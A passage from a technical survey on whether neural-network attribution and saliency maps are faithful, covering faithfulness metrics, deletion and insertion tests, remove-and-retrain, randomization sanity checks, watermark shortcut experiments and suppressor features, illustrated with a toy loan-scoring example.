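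The basic rule and DeepLIFT didn't converge. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, it began to converge too. This is strong evidence that keeping the two signs apart causes the loss, so the finding doesn't apply to every backward pass.

Mixing the rules helps only partly. Sixt and colleagues applied the basic rule in the final dense layers and the alpha-beta rule below them, much like the recipe for tissue images. In one network, the later layers could then brighten or dim whole regions but not change the detail within them. In a ResNet-50, the convergence remained. They suggest that researchers overlooked the problem because nobody had a correct map to compare with, and because the standard test photographs contain only one kind of object.

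*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends such maps as representations of the input information that the network used in its decision, not as scores for the inputs. On this reading, a map could still help a developer see that a network was using a watermark. But this reading drops the original claim that a map divides the score among the pixels, and a doctor who wants to know why the network chose one diagnosis over another would need a different method.

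## What faithfulness means and how it is measured

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. It distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A relevance map can look reasonable even if it is almost identical for a cat and a dog. To catch such faults, an evaluation has to compare the explanation with the model rather than with what people expect to see.

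### Plausibility, stability and accuracy

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a developer trains one model on human-written explanations and uses it to explain another model's decisions. The explanations will probably sound convincing, but nothing in the training connects them to what the other model did. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation as a description of the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

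They therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement. People can't tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model that well wouldn't need an explanation. Comparing highlights with regions that people marked has the same weakness. In the pointing game, for example, a saliency map scores a hit if its strongest point falls inside a box that someone drew around the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, object that if a network recognizes a car by the road beneath it, a map that correctly highlights the road counts as a miss.

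Highlights that help users make better decisions aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. This would help users, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) measured the two properties separately on seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. One method ranked words by attention, the weights a network uses to combine information from different words. Its rankings agreed with the human markings better than those from gradients or LIME on five of the datasets. But on all seven, deleting the words with the most attention lowered the model's confidence less than deleting the words that gradients or LIME ranked highest.

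People also confuse stability with faithfulness. A stable explanation changes little when the input changes little, which seems desirable if the model processes similar inputs in similar ways. But a model may treat two nearly identical inputs differently, and a faithful explanation would then have to change too. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) measure instability as the largest change in an attribution within a small distance of the input. They point out that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect result, so a lender could get one by giving every applicant the same four numbers. They also found that moderate smoothing, similar to SmoothGrad, often improved both stability and faithfulness, so the two aren't always opposed.

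Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the model is right, so Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using the correct answers to grade explanations. If a classifier relies on snow to identify wolves, a faithful explanation highlights the snow.

### Infidelity

Nobody has a correct attribution to compare with, so most tests change the input and check whether the score responds as the explanation implies. Infidelity, the measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed, applies this idea to the numbers in an attribution. If *x* is the input, *s* the score, φ the attribution and *I* a random change to the input, then

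infidelity = average of [ φ·*I* − (*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)) ]²

The product φ·*I* multiplies each feature's attribution by the change in that feature and sums the results to give the predicted drop in the score. The inner bracket is the actual drop, so infidelity is the average squared error of the prediction, and lower is better.

In the "both" version of the loan example, the result depends on which changes the tester makes:

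| Change to the loan file | Infidelity of removal effects (4, 4, 3, 2.5) | Infidelity of Shapley values (2, 2, 3, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one factor, chosen at random | 0 | 2 |
| Remove all four factors | 16 | 0 |

For single removals, the Shapley values for history and utilization are each off by 2, so the average squared error across the four factors is 2. Removing all four factors lowers the score by 9.5, but the removal effects predict a drop of 13.5.

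Yeh and colleagues prove that the method with the lowest infidelity depends on how the tester changes the input. The gradient scores best for tiny changes to one feature at a time, occlusion for removing whole features one at a time, and Shapley values for removing random sets of features with KernelSHAP's weights. So a report that one method has the lowest infidelity may show only that the tester chose changes that guarantee that result.

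### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two tests for rationales, which name features without giving them numbers. If *R* is the set of named features, then

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the named features are deleted, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when everything else is deleted, so a low value is good, despite the name. To test an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues use its top-ranked words as the rationale. They either take as many words as people marked on average in that dataset, or average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

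If the lender names a single factor, the results in the loan example are:

| Factor named | Comprehensiveness, "both" | Sufficiency, "both" | Comprehensiveness, "either" | Sufficiency, "either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history or high utilization | 4 | 9.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 6.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 7 | 2.5 | 7 |

In the "both" version, short history has the best comprehensiveness, because removing it cancels a penalty of 4. It also has the worst sufficiency, because a short history alone adds nothing and the whole 9.5 is lost. Delinquency has the best sufficiency. In the "either" version, delinquency has the best comprehensiveness, while history and utilization have the best sufficiency.

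The tests also conflict on real text. In DeYoung and colleagues' results, gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness for all seven datasets, but attention scored better on sufficiency for five of them, by at most 0.015.

The table uses log-odds, whereas DeYoung and colleagues use the probability of the predicted label. Removing the applicant's short history lowers her probability of default only from 99.99% to 99.59%, so comprehensiveness on their scale is 0.004. A low value can result from the model being very confident, even if the removed input mattered.

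### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues evaluate the whole ranking of an image's pixels:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution.
2. For deletion, remove pixels from the image in that order, starting with the highest, and record the label's probability along the way.
3. For insertion, start with an empty or blurred image, add the pixels in the same order and record the probability again.
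4. Plot each set of probabilities against the fraction of pixels changed, and calculate the area under the curve.

A good ranking should make the probability fall quickly during deletion, which gives a small area under the probability curve, and rise quickly during insertion, which gives a large one.

The same procedure works on the loan file, with the sum of the four scores in place of the area. In the "both" version, no ranking is best at both tests:

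| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Sum (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Sum (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, delinquency, inquiries, utilization | 5.5, 2.5, 0, 0 | 8 | 0, 3, 5.5, 9.5 | 18 |
| Delinquency, inquiries, history, utilization | 6.5, 4, 0, 0 | 10.5 | 3, 5.5, 5.5, 9.5 | 23.5 |

The first ranking has the best possible deletion result, and the second has the best possible insertion result. Removing history early helps break the joint penalty quickly, while adding it late helps raise the score quickly from nothing.

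The conflict can be much larger for photographs. Zhang and Mcmillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, ran both tests on two image datasets and two networks. With the ResNet50 network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, integrated gradients scored much better than Grad-CAM for deletion (0.065 against 0.139, where lower is better) but much worse for insertion (0.154 against 0.563, where higher is better). Integrated gradients had the worst insertion score of any method in all four combinations of dataset and network.

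One explanation, from *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), is that deletion rewards sharp maps that pick out a few decisive regions. Insertion starts with almost no information, so it rewards broader maps that also include useful surroundings. The paper recommends deletion because the altered images stay closer to the original, at least at first.

### Why the tests disagree

Sarpong and Commey report that published evaluations on the same benchmarks reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Shanklin and colleagues argue that looking for one correct test is a mistake, because highlighted features do not amount to a definite claim about the model until someone uses them.

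If a lender's explanation names delinquency, it could mean that the high score depends on the delinquency, or that the delinquency alone is enough to produce a high score. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second. Someone could also read an attribution as a prediction of how the score will change, a ranking, or a way of selecting the top few features.

Shanklin and colleagues break each test down into the altered inputs it uses, the response that counts in the explanation's favour, and the way it combines the results. They do this for eight tests:

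| Claim about the model | Test | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| The attributions predict changes in the score | Infidelity | Compares predicted drops with actual ones |
| | Faithfulness correlation | Replaces random sets of features and correlates their total attributions with the drops |
| The score depends on the highlighted features | Comprehensiveness | Deletes the rationale |
| | Area over the perturbation curve | Replaces top-ranked image regions with random pixels and averages the drops |
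| | Prediction gap on important features | Adds noise to the top features and measures the change |
| The highlighted features support the score | Sufficiency | Keeps only the rationale |
| | Insertion | Adds the top features first |
| | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Adds noise to the other features and checks that little changes |

They also prove that the disagreement doesn't require an unusual model. They construct a score that depends on four features and never falls when a feature is added, along with three attributions for the same input. A different attribution comes first on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

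On this account, the explanation's use should determine the test. An applicant deciding which entry in her file to check for errors needs to know what would happen if that entry changed, so comprehensiveness is closer to her question than sufficiency. A later section applies the account to credit notices. The approach also lets a developer make almost any explanation look faithful by choosing the claim after seeing the results, so the developer should state the claim before running the test.

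Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *DeepFaith*, proving that one explanation can be optimal on ten faithfulness measures at once, including deletion and insertion. But the proof assumes there is an attribution that tracks the drops in the score as closely as possible for every choice of feature sets. They show that such an attribution must rank any two sets of features in the same order as their effects on the score.

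No attribution can do this in the "both" version. Removing history lowers the score more than removing delinquency does (4 against 3), and removing utilization lowers it more than removing inquiries does (4 against 2.5). History and utilization would therefore need a larger total attribution than delinquency and inquiries. But removing history and utilization together lowers the score by 4, while removing delinquency and inquiries together lowers it by 5.5, so history and utilization would also need a smaller total.

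Guo and colleagues also trained a network to produce explanations, and it had the best overall results on the ten measures across 12 tasks. They had used those measures to select its training examples, and its training directly rewarded good scores on one of the measures. This shows that a developer can optimize for many measures together, but the measures still conflict.

### The output and the computation inside

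All eight tests look only at the model's output, so an explanation gets the same result for any two models that always give the same score. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption behind this, which is that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. That assumption can be false. A network could compute the "both" penalty, 4*hu*, in either of these ways:

- 4 × ReLU(*h* + *u* − 1)
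- 4 × (ReLU(*h*) − ReLU(*h* − *u*))

For any given applicant, the two networks produce the same score. The first network adds the factors and compares the sum with a threshold, while the second subtracts one factor from the other. Shanklin and colleagues exclude tests of the internal computation from their account. They regard matching the computation as a different idea of accuracy from the one behind the output tests.

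Zhang and Mcmillan found that an explanation can do well on an output test even when the network processes the altered image differently from the original. They searched for maps with high insertion scores by repeatedly adjusting which pixels to keep to raise the label's probability. On ImageNet with ResNet50, these maps scored 0.849, while the best existing method scored 0.566. But the maps were noisy, and the masked images activated the network's units in unusual patterns.

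In the last feature layer of another network, VGG16, the average squared difference between the activations for the masked and original images was 3.62, compared with 0.57 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. When Zhang and Mcmillan gave the search procedure completely black images, it still produced attributions for more than 92% of them in each of four networks.

They then blocked any adjustment that would push the units' activations further from their original values. The resulting maps kept the difference in VGG16 down to 0.55 and still scored 0.590 for insertion on ImageNet with ResNet50. This version almost never produced an attribution for black images.

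The finding applies only to the insertion test. The unconstrained maps had the worst or joint worst deletion scores, so a developer who ran both tests would have noticed a problem. Similar activations are also only indirect evidence that the network is doing the same computation. Hiding most of an image should change some activations even if the explanation is right, and the constrained maps did well on this measure partly because Zhang and Mcmillan had designed them to. Still, the experiment shows that some pixels can be enough to produce a label even if the network didn't rely on them in the original image.

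### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Deletion and insertion can also produce images unlike anything in the training data, a problem they share with the removal methods they are used to judge. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval patch of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. They therefore add pixels to a blurred copy during insertion. For deletion, they define a missing pixel differently and use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

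*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tries to avoid unfamiliar inputs by training new models on the altered images. The procedure is called remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every image in the dataset.
2. Remove the same share of top-ranked pixels from each image.
3. Train a new model on the altered images, and repeat the training five times to reduce the effect of chance.
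4. Measure how far accuracy has fallen, then repeat the process with a larger share removed.

If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the new model could not get from the remaining ones. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to the small photographs of CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP for deep networks, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

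A poor ROAR result doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. As *GANMEX* (2020) points out, ROAR measures newly trained models, so the result depends more on which features are informative in the dataset than on the model being explained. Suppose a classifier tells wolves from huskies only by the snow, and a map correctly highlights the snow. After the snow is removed, a new classifier can learn to recognize the animals instead, so accuracy may barely fall and the correct explanation will score poorly. The original ROAR paper acknowledges a related problem with redundant features, where accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is removed.

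*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new model can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. For example, if a map highlights exactly the pixels that show a dog, removing them leaves a dog-shaped hole, and the model could identify the dog from that shape.

Remove and debias, or ROAD, is meant to fix this without retraining. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) fills each gap with values estimated from the neighbouring pixels, plus a little noise, which makes its shape harder to detect. The researchers ranked eight attribution methods with and without retraining. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.84 when they removed the most important pixels first and 0.94 when they removed the least important first. ROAD can therefore produce similar rankings without the compute-intensive retraining.

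Rankings that agree with retraining can still be wrong. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD are biased towards blurry maps. There were already signs of this bias in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where Grad-CAM did slightly better than the researchers' own method. They suspected that Grad-CAM's smooth maps were the reason, and when they smoothed their own maps, the difference almost disappeared.

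### A test on breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied how much the choice of replacement matters in a medical setting. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They trained a vision transformer on 792 samples, validated it on 114 and tested it on 116. The model labelled 57% of the test samples correctly, which is poor for a diagnostic tool. This doesn't invalidate the study, because a faithful explanation should describe a weak model as accurately as a strong one.

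The researchers ran the deletion test in steps of 5%. They removed patches by making them black, by making them white, by using the lowest intensity in the image, or by attention masking. Attention masking stops the transformer from using a patch at all. The black and white values were far outside the range of the real scans. These are some of the results, with lower values being better:

| Ranking of patches | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
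|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout combines the attention weights from all layers with gradients for the chosen label. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients over each feature map.

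With black patches, every method scored about the same as a random ranking. The patches seem to disrupt the model so badly that their position hardly matters. With attention masking, the methods were clearly better than random, and some were clearly better than others. Someone who had used only black patches might have concluded that none of the explanations was faithful.

Poolpol and colleagues also say that the ranking of the methods depends on the replacement, but the evidence is weaker. The two best methods swap places between columns, and their confidence intervals overlap in every column. The study also reports two different values (0.412 and about 0.445) for another method, GMAR, under what appears to be the same attention-masking test, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

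Another of their comparisons shows that an evaluation can be unfair if it scores methods that make a map for one label against methods that make the same map for every label. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three labels, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random ranking's 0.512. Much of its advantage over methods that ignore the label therefore came from being given the label to explain.

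For malignant cases, most of the label-specific methods highlighted the lesion, but their deletion scores differed widely, so a radiologist who checked only whether a map covered the lesion would have missed these differences.

### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

If even the tests of faithfulness are this unreliable, it may be better not to depend on post-hoc explanations at all. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2018 that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly. Her argument has these steps:

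1. An explanation is useful only if it is simpler than the model.
2. If an explanation matched the model on every input, it could replace the model, and nobody would need the original.
3. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
4. The person who receives an explanation usually can't tell whether it is wrong in their case.
5. In medicine, lending or criminal justice, a wrong explanation can cause serious harm.
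6. Readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones, especially for data in tables.
7. Developers should therefore use readable models for such decisions.

Jacovi and Goldberg accept something close to the third step. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will deviate from that reasoning for some inputs. But they conclude that researchers should stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since almost any method fails that standard once someone finds a counterexample. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for particular tasks or kinds of input. A method might be reliable for film reviews, for example, but not for answering questions.

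They also warn against assuming that a model's built-in explanations are faithful. Researchers once treated attention weights as such an explanation, but later work cast doubt on them. Some text models offer a stronger case for faithfulness because one part selects a few words and another makes the prediction from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard the selected words, called rationales, as faithful by construction. But the part that selects the words reads the whole text, so it may in effect have already made the decision, for reasons the selected words don't reveal.

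Shanklin and colleagues' account suggests a more direct reply to Rudin, aimed at the second and third steps. Those steps treat an explanation as a substitute for the model, and a substitute must match the model's output for every input. Many attributions describe only a small part of what a model does, and they can be accurate about that part while leaving out the rest. For example, "Removing the delinquency lowers this applicant's score by 3" is exactly true in both versions of the loan example, and it could be just as true of a network with millions of parameters.

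This reply defends an explanation only when people use it for what it is meant to show. The Shapley values in the loan example are exact averages, but an applicant could still misread the 2 for utilization as the number of points she would save by paying down her cards. The lender could prevent this by giving her the one-line formula. Rudin's conclusion is therefore persuasive when a model this simple predicts defaults well enough. It is much harder to apply to photographs or long texts, for which readable models are often unavailable.

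## Whether highlights depend on what the model has learned

The best-known success of highlighting is the discovery that an image classifier recognized horses partly by a photographer's copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes the small patterns in a picture and passes the summary to a linear model. The two did almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier.

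The researchers made heat maps for both models with relevance propagation, which passes a model's score back to the pixels. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted a tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse. They call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on the facial expressions of the people who questioned him.

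Reading maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped the maps of all the horse pictures by similarity. The four groups highlighted a horse with a rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, a tag in an upright picture, and a tag in a wide one. The same procedure showed that the deep network recognized aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding added to make each photograph square, a fault they had missed when they looked through its maps by hand.

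The horse map drew attention to the tag, and the edited pictures showed that the tag mattered. Those pictures would have been just as convincing if someone had found the tag by browsing through the photographs. The case therefore shows that a map can lead a developer to a real fault, but not that the map highlighted the tag because the classifier relied on it. A method that highlights anything with sharp edges might have found the tag too.

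### Randomizing the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps depend on learning at all. Their main test destroys what a network has learned and checks whether its maps change:

1. Make a map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the top layer with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Work down through the layers in the same way until no trained weights are left.
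4. Compare each new map with the original.

They ran this test on the image classifier Inception v3, in 17 stages, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

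| Method | After randomizing weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Map stays almost the same | Map changes, but still highlights most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the digit remains visible |

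The last row shows that the result can depend on whether the map keeps the signs of the attributions. When Adebayo and colleagues kept them, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers, but the maps stayed similar when they ignored the signs, as many heat maps do. Both methods assign zero attribution to black pixels, so a white stroke still stands out from a black background. If a white pixel has the value 1 and randomization changes its gradient from 3 to −3, its attribution changes sign but looks the same in a map without signs.

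Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explain why with a very small network. It slides a 3-by-3 filter over the picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Each pixel away from the border affects nine ReLUs, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the active ones. Inside a smooth area, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same around every pixel, so every pixel has the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, so the outline shows up even if the filter weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they don't prove it.

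An outline of the right object can mislead users because it looks like a sensible explanation. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation for a scan stays the same when the diagnoses are randomly assigned, it can't have explained how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

### Disputes over the randomization test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that randomizing a network's weights should affect its explanations, but they object to ranking methods by how much the maps change. Several of them had helped develop relevance propagation, which does poorly in such rankings, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their main objection is mathematical and can be checked independently. A method that produced random noise would get a nearly perfect score,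 because two unrelated noise maps have almost nothing in common. Noise in gradient maps also helps them score well.

Binder and colleagues also ran a faithfulness test on 1,000 photographs and three networks. They replaced the highest-ranked patches with blurred ones and measured how far each network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This is nearly the reverse of the randomization ranking.

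Part of their explanation is that randomizing a network's upper layers leaves its trained lower layers intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, and both feed into a unit with random weights. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. In one such network, randomizing a single layer left the scores for the 1,000 labels strongly correlated with the originals.

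Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be pass or fail. Their argument explains why maps should stay somewhat similar while part of the network is intact. It is a weaker defence of guided backpropagation, whose maps for Inception hardly changed even after Adebayo and colleagues randomized every layer.

### Tasks with a planted answer

The choice of pictures can also affect the result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. Trained and random networks may both respond to it, so similar maps could both be correct. They therefore built tasks in which they knew what a trained network had to use:

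- They deleted the lower half of some digits and trained a network to tell which pictures were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another learned to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy.
- They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included espresso, so the network had to ignore the baboon.

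In the examples Yona and Greenfeld show, guided backpropagation passed. Its map for the network that named digits highlighted the digit, and its map for the other network highlighted the added shape. For the paired photographs, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map covered both pictures. The plain gradient did equally well, so they conclude that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

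This is evidence that guided backpropagation can reflect training, but the researchers judged the maps by eye, and the network for paired photographs was right only about 77% of the time. The result is also compatible with the earlier finding that people couldn't tell from these maps which of two objects a label referred to. The maps may leave out baboons when a network has learned to ignore them, but still be the same for "cat" and "dog" when a network recognizes both.

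Planted answers are useful only if the model needs the planted feature. If it can reach high accuracy another way, a map that omits the feature may be right. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, adds that a method may recover a planted answer but do worse on a real dataset. If the planted shape is easy to see, a method could also find it without using anything the model learned.

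### The same watermark after different training

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this possibility with a watermark like the one in the horse photographs. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a pale, translucent watermark over part of the image, so the mark helped to distinguish dogs from cats. In the balanced version, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, which made it useless for telling them apart. The last version had no watermarks.

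They trained 25 networks on each version and tested every network on all three. The results below are the chance that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Training pictures | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
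| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row had learned to use the watermark. They did best when it was a clue and much worse when it wasn't. If heat maps show what a network has learned, the heat maps for these networks should give the watermark more importance than those for the other networks do.

Clark and colleagues made maps with five methods. Besides integrated gradients and two rules for relevance propagation, they used deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP values from gradients. They ignored signs and divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole picture. A result of 2 means that a watermark pixel got twice the average. For test pictures with a visible watermark, the results were:

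| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Relevance propagation, epsilon rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Relevance propagation, alpha-beta rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The watermark got roughly twice the average importance regardless of how the network had been trained. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, gave it 1.7 times the average. In the same pictures without the watermark, that area got close to average importance.

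Across all the pictures and networks, the presence of the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in these results, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a clue or balanced in training explained only 2–3%. Including the networks trained without watermarks raised the share explained by training to 8–31%, mostly because those networks gave the watermark the most importance.

The figure of 2–3% makes the effect of training look smaller than it is. Half the pictures in the calculation had no watermark, so training had little chance to matter for them. In the confounded and balanced networks, the watermark's presence explained 61–70% of the variation, and training explained roughly 5–10% of the rest. Under the alpha-beta rule, the watermark's importance exceeded the average by 100% when it had been a clue and by 70% when it hadn't.

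But this difference is little help to a developer, who normally has one network and nothing to compare it with. A result of 2 could mean that the network relies on the watermark, or that any visible watermark would get this result. Treating a higher result as stronger evidence of reliance would also be misleading, because the networks that had never learned the shortcut had the highest results.

### Could the highlighted watermark be faithful?

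Clark and colleagues conclude that what stands out in a picture determines the maps much more than what the network has learned. But a map that highlights a watermark can still be faithful, because a network can react to something it never saw in training. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean pictures but 0.85 on the confounded ones. The underlying photographs were the same, so the watermark must have changed the networks' outputs. The drop was smaller when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, which suggests that the watermark pushed the outputs towards "cat". A faithful map should therefore highlight it, even though these networks had learned nothing about watermarks.

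This defence is harder to make for the balanced networks. They scored 0.89 on all three test sets, so the watermark can't have pushed their scores far in one direction, yet the watermark still got 1.3–1.7 times the average importance. Its effects may cancel out. If one watermark pixel contributes +5 and another −5, their total is 0, but a map without signs shows both pixels as important. A more direct test would be to remove the watermark from each picture and compare the change in the score with the change in the signed attributions.

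Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures looked the same, and the newly trained networks classified them about equally well. But Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was there than when it wasn't. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still highlighted the watermark.

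This resembles the problem of the black reference. When 0 means white, a reference of zeros is a white picture, and a pale watermark differs less from it than from a black one. Each map may therefore be correct for its own reference. But a developer who isn't aware of this can mistake the watermark for important or unimportant depending on how the software stores brightness.

A similar experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods, all except deconvolution, gave more importance to brightness in lighter pictures and less in darker ones, whether or not brightness had been a clue in training.

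These results weaken the horse example but don't overturn it. The two models in that study had different maps for the same picture, which wouldn't happen if the maps depended only on the picture. But the models also differed in design, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used different propagation rules for them, so training may not have caused the difference. Clark and colleagues kept the design and the rules the same and changed only the training. However, they tested one small type of network with the methods' default settings, and they didn't measure whether the animals got even more importance than the watermark.

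Their results also affect tests in which researchers plant the features a method should highlight. If researchers insert bright artificial lesions into medical scans, for example, a method may highlight them only because they stand out. Clark and colleagues recommend planting features that blend into the background.

### Suppressors

A balanced watermark could be useful to a network even though it doesn't indicate which animal is in the image. The watermark distorts the pixels beneath it, and a network might use its appearance to correct the distortion. A feature is called a suppressor if it carries no information about the answer by itself but a good model uses it to cancel noise in another feature.

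Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example with two features. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Without the random noise in their version, the relationship is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes

where diabetes is 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise. A model can recover the diagnosis by subtracting the effect of breakfast:

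score = (glucose − 85 − 0.4 × carbohydrates) / 40

Suppose two patients both have a glucose reading of 125. The one who has eaten nothing scores 1, which means diabetes, and the one who has eaten 100 grams of carbohydrates scores 0. Compared with a reference patient who has a reading of 85 and has eaten nothing, the patient who ate gets an attribution of +1 for glucose and −1 for carbohydrates.

In this example, people with and without diabetes eat the same breakfasts, so the carbohydrates alone don't help predict the diagnosis. But the model needs them to tell the two patients apart. The −1 accurately describes the model's arithmetic, but a reader who took it as a medical finding might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

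A suppressor can even have a larger weight than the informative feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, analyse a case with one informative feature and one suppressor whose noise is correlated. If the informative feature has a weight of 1 in the best linear model, the suppressor's weight is

−*c* × *s*₁ / *s*₂

where *c* is the correlation, *s*₁ is the size of the noise in the informative feature and *s*₂ is its size in the suppressor. With a correlation of 0.9 and five times as much noise in the informative feature, the suppressor's weight is −4.5.

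### Must an important feature be informative?

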